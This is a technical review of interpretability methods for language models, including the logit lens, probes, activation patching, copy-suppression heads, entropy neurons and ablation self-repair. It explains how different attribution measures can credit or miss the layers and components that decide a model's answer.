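Before the jump, accuracy is near 25%, the same as random guessing. The vector at the answer position may not yet contain any information about the right option. Or it may contain that information in directions that the unembedding doesn't map to the answer letters, in which case the jump marks where the model converts the information into a letter.

Llama's results with other labels favour the second explanation, at least for that model. On the same QASC questions, its accuracy before layer 18 was 43% with digits and 42% with Roman numerals. Changing the labels seems unlikely to have affected how much of the answer Llama had computed by that depth. More likely, the lens could decode part of the answer with those labels but not with letters.

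More direct evidence comes from ordinary text classification. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared two properties of the vectors at each layer. Separability is how well a trained linear classifier can tell vectors from different classes apart. Alignment is how closely the direction that separates the classes matches the difference between the labels' unembedding columns. They proved that the logit lens can't be more accurate than the best linear boundary, and that it reaches this limit if the two directions match and no token outside the label set outranks the labels.

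In Llama 2 70B, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment rose later. The logit lens can therefore miss classes that a classifier can already separate. Disabling the 10% of attention heads that most strongly copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token cut the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeats the layer-by-layer finding on three datasets. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on analogy questions with answer options, a linear classifier typically found the correct option at earlier layers of Gemma-2-9B than the logit lens did.

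A trained classifier, or probe, may pick up information that the model never uses to answer. Kongmanee points out that probes often reach high accuracy too easily on simple classification tasks with long vectors.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions on elementary science. They trained probes at several positions instead of only the last. At the line break after the final option, a probe could identify the winning option in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the answer position, probes did poorly until the later layers.

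To test what information the early probe used, the team shuffled the letters and kept the option texts in place. The probe at the line break could still identify the position of the winning text but not the letter to output, while near the answer position the letter could be identified but not the text's position. The models seem to represent the choice first as a position, such as "the third option", and convert it into a letter later. A lens applied to the letters at the answer position would show nothing during the first step, and then a jump.

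The early signal may not be a decision either. Wong and colleagues took the part of the vector that the probe reads, copied it from one run into another, and measured how much of the original answer's logit returned. The effect was negligible at the line break after the options but large at the last token before the answer. They conclude that the early signal doesn't control the output by itself. But copying only the few directions that a probe uses could miss what later layers respond to. When they copied whole vectors at the line breaks after the individual options, they restored all of the lost logit in Llama under one condition but only 18% under another. In Qwen, they restored between 71% and 91%.

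A strong reading of an answer, even at the right position, doesn't necessarily show that the model has decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied models that discuss several candidates in writing before they answer. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer from the same vector. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The probes were reading the next word rather than the eventual answer. This pattern isn't universal, because in a different set-up, with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate.

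In *The Hard Decision Layer*, the next word is the answer, so the lens can't distinguish choosing an answer from preparing to output it. The jump at Qwen's layer 25 shows where the answer becomes readable as a letter. Showing that the model makes its choice there would require an intervention, which the paper doesn't include.

### Patching and decoding the same model

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) combined the logit lens with an intervention of this kind. They asked a model the same question twice, reordering the options so that the right answer was A in one run and B in the other, and kept only the questions it got right both times. Then they copied the vector at the answer position from the B run into the A run, one layer at a time. Because both runs use the same letters, the test shows at which layer the choice among them becomes fixed, which Gupta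 and colleagues' test could not show.

In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying a vector changed the answer from A to B only when the vector came from layer 24 or later. This held for a simple task of copying a colour from the prompt and for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, although HellaSwag also showed small effects at layers 22 and 23. When the team patched attention heads one by one, a single head in layer 24 accounted for the effect.

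Using the logit lens, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the logit and probability of the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. Measuring contribution by the increase in probability would therefore attribute most of the prediction to those two layers and little to layer 24, even though layer 24 had the decisive effect on the choice. They suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn what layer 24 provides into higher scores for the letter. They also warn that negative lens results in early layers are uninformative. The same caution applies to the chance accuracy before the hard decision layer.

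They recorded both logits and probabilities because each can reveal effects that the other misses. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens without changing the probabilities, so using logits alone would overstate its contribution. Probabilities also show whether the answer letters have become more likely than the rest of the vocabulary, and they can be compared across models with different logit scales. Logits can reveal components that lower the score of an already unlikely letter, as in Zhang and Nanda's experiments.

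Early in training, a model can rank the options correctly without giving the right answer much probability. Olmo's base model learned the multiple-choice format between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to nearly 100%. The gaps between the letters' logits were still small then, and the model put most of the probability on the right letter only after much more training.

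The lens also distinguished the roles of the attention and MLP sublayers. At layer 29, the MLP raised the logits of all four letters by about the same amount, so it barely changed the differences between them. The attention sublayers at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened those differences. Layer 29 therefore seems both to shift probability toward the four letters and to separate them from each other, provided its MLP raised their logits more than those of the rest of the vocabulary. Measuring only the increase in an answer's probability across the whole layer would combine these two effects.

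### When ordering comes before gathering

Another test by Wiegreffe and colleagues complicates the sequence that Gupta and colleagues describe. In this test, the right option stayed in the same position, but one run labeled the options with letters and the other with digits. Copying the vector changed the answer from one kind of label to the other only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, Olmo selects a position five layers before it selects the set of labels. This order fits Wong and colleagues' finding, in other models, that the winning position is readable before the letter.

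In such a model, the probability increase would give very little credit to the choice itself, as in the lower half of the first table. The log-probability increase might not help either, because at layer 24 the model may represent its choice only as a position in the list. The lens would then show little change in the letters' combined probability or in each letter's share of it.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found a similar arrangement among attention heads. They gave Llama 3 8B eight labelled examples and then a new text to classify. To find heads that bring up the set of labels, they measured how much of each head's output lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding columns. To find heads that pick the right label, they measured each head's contribution to the logit gap between the right label and the wrong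 ones, then divided it by the first score.

The first score doesn't measure gathering alone, because that space also contains the differences between the labels, so a head that only reorders the labels can score highly. Even so, disabling the top 3% of label-set heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of label-choosing heads cut that share by only about 10 points, but lowered accuracy by about 30 points.

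The label-set heads were significantly deeper in the model than the label-choosing ones. The paper doesn't report probability increases by layer, but the formula suggests that most of the increase would come from the deeper heads, which make the whole set of labels more probable. Heads that favour the right label while all the labels are still improbable would add almost nothing to its probability.

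The change comes especially late when the labels are unfamiliar. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the given labels, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. If each layer's contribution were measured by the increase in the probability of "Q", the switching layer would probably account for a large part of the total, whether or not the model had already selected the first option in an earlier layer.

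## Layers that lower tokens or change only the model's confidence

A layer can reorder the candidates by lowering the logits of some of them instead of raising the target's. It can also rescale all the logits together, which changes the probabilities but not the order. The table shows the effect of four such changes on the invented distribution from earlier, in which the target has 0.30, the rival 0.40 and two other tokens 0.15 each. "Direct share" is the component's contribution to the target's logit, as measured by direct logit attribution.

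| What the component does | Direct share | Target's probability afterwards | Log-probability increase | Change in logit difference, target minus rival | Target's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the rival's logit by 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Raises the rival's logit by 1 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.52 | −1 | 2 → 2 |
| Lowers the target's logit by 1 | −1 | 0.14 | −0.79 | −1 | 2 → 4 |
| Halves every logit through the final normalisation | 0 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.14 | 2 → 2 |

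Direct logit attribution assigns a score of zero to three of the four components. When a component lowers only the rival token's logit, the probabilities of all the other tokens, including the target, rise by the same factor. Layer B in the earlier example kept the target's probability at 0.30 only because it also raised the logits of the other two tokens.

Researchers have found components in real models that resemble each row.

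### Copy suppression

The best-studied example of lowering a rival is a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7, which is the eighth head of the eleventh layer because the numbering starts at zero. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that a word from the prompt will come next, here "love".
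2. At the last position, head 10.7 attends back to the place where "love" appeared.
3. The head adds a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Two tests of the head's weights support the second and third steps. To test the second, the team gave the attention calculation a token's column of the unembedding matrix, as if the stream were predicting that token. The head's strongest match was the same token in 95.72% of cases. To test the third, they calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to a single token, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token's logit was among the ten that fell most.

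The head behaves similarly on real text. In a sample of web pages, when it attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases. When it lowered another token more, the two were often closely related, such as "prison" when the earlier token was "prisons".

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the scores of attended tokens, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens ranked highest by the logit lens as next-token predictions. They replaced the rest with averages and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output. This divergence was 76.9% smaller than when they averaged out the head's whole direct contribution, so they attribute 76.9% of the head's effect to copy suppression.

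This figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss aren't allowed to cancel out. The team's explanation is that a head can change the logit of a very improbable correct token, which alters the loss but barely changes the KL divergence. The two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 had the highest score.

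If the target is "war", the head's direct share is close to zero, because it doesn't write towards "war". The head still raises the probability and log-probability of "war", by an amount that depends on how probable "love" was before the head suppressed it. It also raises the logit difference between "war" and "love", but has almost no effect on the difference between "war" and a rival that isn't in the prompt, such as "hate". A researcher who ranked heads by their direct share of the correct token's logit would therefore miss this one on the prompts where it helps.

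### When the copied token is the right answer

Copy suppression also lowers the target's logit when copying is correct. Before copy suppression was described, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so the team called them negative name movers.

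To measure each head's direct effect, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and passed the replacement only to the final logits. The lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank when they replaced the output of the name movers, but grew when they replaced that of heads 10.7 and 11.10. They also applied each head's weights to a sample of names and reversed the sign of the result. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name itself then ranked among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

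Copy suppression explains why a head would lower the right answer's logit. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other copied token. In this task, unlike in the "love" example, the copied token is correct. Even with this suppression, GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

For these heads, the direct share, probability increase, log-probability increase and logit difference for "Mary" are all negative. Head 11.10 is the one Zhang and Nanda missed when they measured patching effects in probability, though they detected it using KL divergence.

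The logit difference between the names does not measure any boost that a negative head gives to other tokens. The right name averaged 49% probability, and its average logit lead of 3.56 made it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name, so other tokens would have about half of the probability on a typical prompt.

Copy suppression also complicates removal experiments. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the name movers, later heads partly made up for the loss. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying left to suppress.

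It isn't clear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may reduce overconfidence or correct crude copying by earlier layers. The heads could also offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, since the team also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

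MLP neurons, like attention heads, can suppress tokens. Lad and colleagues classified these neurons by their effect on the logits. "Prediction" neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and "suppression" neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the depth, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. Late MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B also seem to lower the leading token.

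### Late suppression in character counting

More worryingly, late layers may override a correct answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that this happens when models count letters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The base models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

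Yet the models did have information about the count. The team trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the number of letters from the residual stream. On words not used in training, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate in most layers at the word's last token, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was already missing there.

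To find where the models go wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens before and after each sublayer and calculated

probability gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the correct count

They did this for about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, and treated growth in the gap as suppression of the correct count.

| Sublayer | Growth in the gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Growth in the gap, Llama 3.2 3B |
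|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention of the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP of the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

This measure doesn't distinguish suppressing the right answer from promoting a wrong one. If the probability of the correct count rises from 10% to 15% while that of the wrong answer rises from 20% to 60%, the gap grows by 35 points even though the correct count has become more likely. The paper's figures suggest this may have happened in Qwen. The last layer raised the probability of the favoured wrong answer by about 30%, while the gap grew by only 17 points. If both figures are in percentage points and cover the same prompts, the probability of the correct count also rose by about 13 points in that layer.

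Studying only prompts that the model gets wrong adds to the problem. The wrong answer must end up ahead on those prompts, so the gap has to grow at some layer. If Qwen's last layer pushed towards "1" on every prompt, it would help on the one third of prompts where "1" is correct, but an analysis of wrong answers would include only the cases where it hurts.

Activation patching provides some evidence independent of the lens. Datta and colleagues changed the word or the letter in a prompt, then copied parts of the original run into the altered one and measured the correct count's lead over the other two numbers. Copying in one of Qwen's heads, which they label L32 H4 and place in the final layer, reduced that lead by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. The model originally favoured the correct count on these prompts, so this head works against the right answer even when the model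 gets it right. But the score was again a logit difference, so the head could be raising the other numbers' logits rather than lowering the correct count's.

The direct share of the correct count's centred logit would help settle the question. It is negative for a component that lowers the correct count and near zero for one that only raises "1", while the probability increase and the logit difference against "1" are negative for both. The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, that the count is readable at the word and the last layers move the models towards answers that ignore it.

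### Entropy neurons

The final-layer neurons mentioned earlier, which change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, are called entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that they have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

This is possible because some directions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding. The researchers split GPT-2 Small's unembedding into 768 perpendicular directions and ranked them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one, which drops to nearly zero for about the last dozen. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output lengthens the final vector, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks every logit. For example, if a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of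 the stream and equally long, the total length grows by a factor of √2 and all the logits shrink by about 29%.

To test this mechanism, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, both normally and with the normalisation divisor frozen. They call the change with the divisor frozen the "direct effect". For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and most of it for some. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

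Direct logit attribution with a frozen divisor therefore gives an entropy neuron almost no credit. The probability increase does register its effect, because the logit lens recalculates the normalisation, but the sign depends on the target's position. If β multiplies every logit, the target's log probability changes with β at the rate

z_t − (sum over j of p_j × z_j) = log p_t + H

where H is the entropy and β starts at 1. A slight shrinking of the logits thus lowers the target's probability if it is above exp(−H), and raises it if it is below. In the invented distribution, exp(−H) is 0.27, so the target loses a little from its 0.30. A token in first place never gains from shrinking.

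The logit difference can be misleading because shrinking the logits moves every difference towards zero, which makes a target with a lower logit than its rival seem to improve. In the last row of the first table, the logit difference rises by 0.14 even though the target's probability falls and its rank stays the same.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378, is especially active on repeated text. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, the model can copy its predictions from the first passage and becomes very confident. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first passage lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident. Disabling three attention heads that continue repeated sequences reduced the neuron's activation to nearly its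 first-passage level, which suggests that the neuron responds to the copying itself.

Models may adjust their confidence earlier in the stack too. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. On MMLU, they found that upper layers kept correcting the model's confidence after its answer had stopped changing, a contribution that an accuracy score would not show. Changing the residual stream along a few directions improved calibration without harming accuracy.

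Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why instruction-tuned models differ in confidence from their base versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that both have largely the same entropy neurons. However, the paper identified these neurons from their weights, so they could still be more or less active after further training.

### Token-frequency neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* also describes neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble these frequencies, so moving the output towards them usually lowers the model's confidence.

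The researchers counted every token in the training data of Pythia 410M, took the logarithm of each token's frequency, and subtracted the average logarithm. The resulting numbers, one per token, define a direction in the space of logits. The researchers then measured how removing each last-layer neuron's contribution affected the loss, first letting the logits move along that direction and then preventing it. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the logits couldn't move along that direction.

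Unlike a pure rescaling, this kind of change can reorder tokens. Suppose "the" is 100 times as common as "Rome", and a neuron adds 0.2 times each token's log frequency to its logit. The logit of "the" then rises by 0.2 × log(100), or about 0.92, relative to that of "Rome". If "Rome" was the top token and led "the" by less than 0.92, "the" now ranks above it.

When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M is more active, it brings the output closer to the word frequencies, surprisingly by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

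Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons, because they act through the unembedding. A neuron that favours rare words has a negative share for a common target and a positive share for a rare one. Its contribution to the logit difference is near zero when the target and the rival are about equally common, as "Mary" and "John" might be, so a test with two such names would not detect the neuron even if it greatly changed the probability of both. If the target is rarer than the rival, the neuron could appear to favour the right answer when it only favours rare words.

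### Does a negative score mean harm?

A component can lower the target's probability on most prompts and still improve the model. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a copied token on each of ten prompts. The copied token is correct on nine of them, and on the tenth the correct token has a probability of 0.1%. If a component lowers the copied token's logit by 2.4 on every prompt, the copied token's probability falls to 90%, and the correct token's probability on the tenth prompt rises to 1%.

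| | Nine prompts where copying is right | One prompt where copying is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability increase of the true token | −9 points | 0.9 points | −8.0 points |
| Log-probability increase of the true token | −0.10 | 2.30 | 0.14 |

The average loss falls from 0.70 to 0.56, but the average probability increase is negative. The probability average gives much more weight to a fall from 99% to 90% than to a rise from 0.1% to 1%, whereas the rise lowers the component's training loss far more than the fall raises it.

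Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is confident and right, but prevents large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one passage, the model was too sure that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

A few confident mistakes can dominate a model's average loss. After Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation from GPT-2 XL, its average loss on one large collection of text was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median loss was about 1 for both models. The researchers think the modified model was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. The experiment shows why a model might benefit from components that hold confidence down, though it doesn't show that entropy neurons would have prevented the overconfidence.

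A negative score on a single prompt is weak evidence of harm, and so is a negative average over prompts that the model gets right. In Wang and colleagues' task, copying the name is almost always correct, so the negative name movers look purely harmful. On ordinary web text, head 10.7 reduces the average loss, although McDougall and colleagues found that it hurts on almost as many tokens as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 hurt on most tokens but still helped on average.

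A negative score is even weaker evidence of harm when the target is the model's own final choice, because that choice may be wrong. A component that reduces the model's overconfidence in a wrong answer gets a negative score even though its effect is useful.

Datta and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour "1" because most letters that appear in a word appear only once. The late layers' push towards "1" in the counting experiment might therefore reduce the loss on ordinary text while producing wrong answers on a test with equal numbers of ones, twos and threes. To test this, researchers would have to remove the push and measure the average loss on both kinds of text.

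## Removing a layer and measuring what changes

A removal experiment measures a component's effect through all later layers, so it can detect the contribution of a reordering layer whose benefit appears only in those layers. The measurement also includes how later layers respond to the damage, which can hide a contribution.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines an indirect effect alongside the direct and total effects used so far. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when a layer's output is replaced in the input to later layers but not in the final sum. For the direct effect, the layer's output is replaced only in the final sum, and the later layers' outputs are held fixed. The total effect includes both changes.

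For example, suppose the target leads its only rival by 2 logits. One layer adds 2 to this lead, and a later layer responds by subtracting 1.4. The researcher then removes the earlier layer's output.

| What the removal changes | Target's lead | Change | Target's probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | | 88.1% | |
| The layer's own output (direct) | 0.0 | −2.0 | 50.0% | −38.1 points |
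| The later layer's response (indirect) | 3.4 | +1.4 | 96.8% | +8.7 points |
| Both (total) | 1.4 | −0.6 | 80.2% | −7.9 points |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when measured in logits, provided the normalisation divisor is frozen. When measured in probabilities, they add up to −29.4 points, but the total effect is −7.9 points.

### What to put in the layer's place

Zero ablation replaces the layer's output with zeros, which is the same as skipping the layer. Mean ablation substitutes the layer's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation substitutes the layer's output on another prompt, and researchers usually repeat this with several prompts and average the effects.

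Mean and resample ablation measure the effect of what a layer does for a particular prompt, while zero ablation measures the effect of its entire output. If a layer adds the same vector on every prompt, mean and resample ablation change nothing, because the replacement equals the original. Zero ablation might still ruin the prediction if later layers rely on that vector.

All three methods can give later layers an input that no real text would produce. A fall in accuracy may then come from the strange input rather than from losing what the layer contributes. McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled method because the layer produces the replacement vector on some prompt. But combining that vector with the rest of the residual stream can still create an unnatural input.

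Zero ablation also tends to change the length of the residual stream the most. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Removing the head shrank the final normalisation divisor on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A smaller divisor enlarges every logit. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

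Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that the same ablation can also be mild on one prompt and drastic on another. They paired true statements with false ones that differed in a single attribute, and asked models for a verdict. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. The normal run has λ = 1, the midpoint has λ = 0, and swapping in the partner's activation has λ = −1. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and −3 on the false one. Zeroing it gives λ = 0 and removes the distinction. If the two activations are 3 and 1, zeroing gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false one. An average over many prompts mixes these cases.

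### When the benefit appears only later

In the earlier invented example, layer B moves the target into first place by halving the rival's probability, while the target's probability stays at 0.30. Layer D only swaps the rival with another token. The table shows how removing each of these layers changes the model's final output.

| Outcome | B removed, no later layer | B removed, a later layer multiplies the logits by 4 | D removed, the same later layer |
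|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability | 0 | −0.229 | 0 |
| Logit difference, target minus rival | −0.69 | −2.77 | −3.92 |
| Target's rank | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

Removing a layer changes which runs the researcher compares, but the choice of output measure matters as much as before. Removing B lowers the target's probability only if a later layer uses B's reordering to raise it. If B is the last layer, its removal effect on that probability is zero, as is its probability increase. The logit difference still gives D the largest score, although D does not help the target.

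Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, report a delayed benefit in a real model. They used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions and subtracted the highest wrong option's logit from the correct option's. In Llama 3 8B, the average difference was negative before layer 18 and positive from layer 18 on. They then removed layers around layer 18 and measured accuracy.

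| Test | Without 16 | Without 17 | Without 18 | Without 19 | Without 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 82.8% | 72.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 68.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 51.0% |
| MMLU (exams) | 64.4% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 54.5% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 77.9% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 77.8% |

On three of these tests, removing layer 17 does much more damage than removing layer 18, where the correct option first leads on average. A researcher who credited the layer where the correct option first leads would therefore choose the wrong layer on those tests. Later layers evidently need something from layer 17 to put the correct option first, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is a partial reordering or something the lens can't detect.

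Shi and colleagues conclude more broadly that the layers before the transition are fragile and those after it are largely redundant. Layer 16 doesn't fit this pattern well, since removing it lowers the ARC-Challenge score no more than removing layer 19 does. They also found that adding noise to the stream hurts more before the transition than after it, but early noise also passes through more layers that could amplify it.

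Testing layers one at a time can also hide their contribution, as the last column shows. The model scores about 82% on ARC-Challenge with either layer 18 or layer 19 removed, so each looks dispensable, but it scores 65.7% with both removed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers often make up for a missing one. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt would be "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The target t was the model's own top token, and they scored each attention sublayer at the last position in two ways:

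unembedding impact = a_l · (w_t − w̄) / s

ablation impact = centred logit of t with a_l replaced − centred logit of t in the normal run

The first score is the direct share from direct logit attribution, with the divisor s frozen. The second is the total effect, averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts. The MLP sublayers were scored in the same way.

Removing a sublayer takes away its direct share and may also disrupt later layers that use its output. The team therefore expected the total effect of removal to be at least as large as the direct share. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two scores were only weakly correlated before the late layers. The earliest layers were an exception, with large total effects and almost no direct share.

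To find out why, they removed one attention sublayer at a time and recalculated the direct share of every later sublayer. When they removed the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 added much more to the target's logit than usual, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less once the attention sublayer that promoted it was gone.

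The team then added up these changes:

compensation = sum over later sublayers of (direct share after removal − direct share before)

Compensation matched the lost direct share most closely at layer 23, with 92% of the variance explained. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a sublayer there that adds 1 to the target's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Attention contributed more of the compensation in earlier layers, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

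A toy model in the paper shows why a removal effect of zero is ambiguous. Let a component pass on its input, x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is a later component's contribution. There are two simple ways for y to stay the same when x is set to zero:

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is zero with or without the component, because the later component always cancels it.
- Self-repair: f = 0 normally, but f = u when x is missing. The component supplies the whole output in the normal run, and a backup supplies it otherwise.

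Removal gives the same score in both cases, even though the component contributes nothing to the output in the first and everything in the second. To tell the cases apart, you have to compare what the later component does in the runs with and without the removal.

It isn't clear why a model would compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components might occasionally break during training, which would favor robustness.

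### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole attention sublayer is a drastic change, so the compensation might have been a reaction to its size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested single heads instead, on ordinary text and in several model families. It defines

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the logit.

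Part of it needs no response from any later attention or MLP sublayer. If S is the normalisation divisor before the removal and S′ the one after it, the logit z_t changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × z_t + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head added 0.5 to it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the smaller divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. The paper estimates that this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but presents the figure as a rough guide because extreme percentages had to be capped.

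Rescaling preserves the ranking, so this kind of repair can't restore the original order. If removing a head moved a rival token ahead of the target, the smaller divisor would only widen the rival's lead, even though the target's own logit could look mostly repaired.

Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved differed between prompts.

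### Backups and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a head's contribution self-repair can hide. Removing all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small changed the correct name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads took over. When the team removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

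Neither group looks important on its own. The name movers have a small removal effect because the backups replace them, and a backup has a small effect while the name movers do the work. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their remedy is to measure each component's removal effect twice, with and without the main heads, and to rank components by how much it grows:

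score = size of the effect with the main heads removed − size of the effect in the intact model

This score separated the known backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used the intact model alone. However, a researcher must already know which main components to remove in order to use it.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensating components switch on at all. They propose that such a component opposes the main signal all the time, and that removal merely takes away what it was opposing. They first found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. Then they varied the dose λ of these core neurons and measured each later component's contribution to the correct verdict's logit lead. For most components it was close to a straight line:

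contribution = baseline + γ × λ

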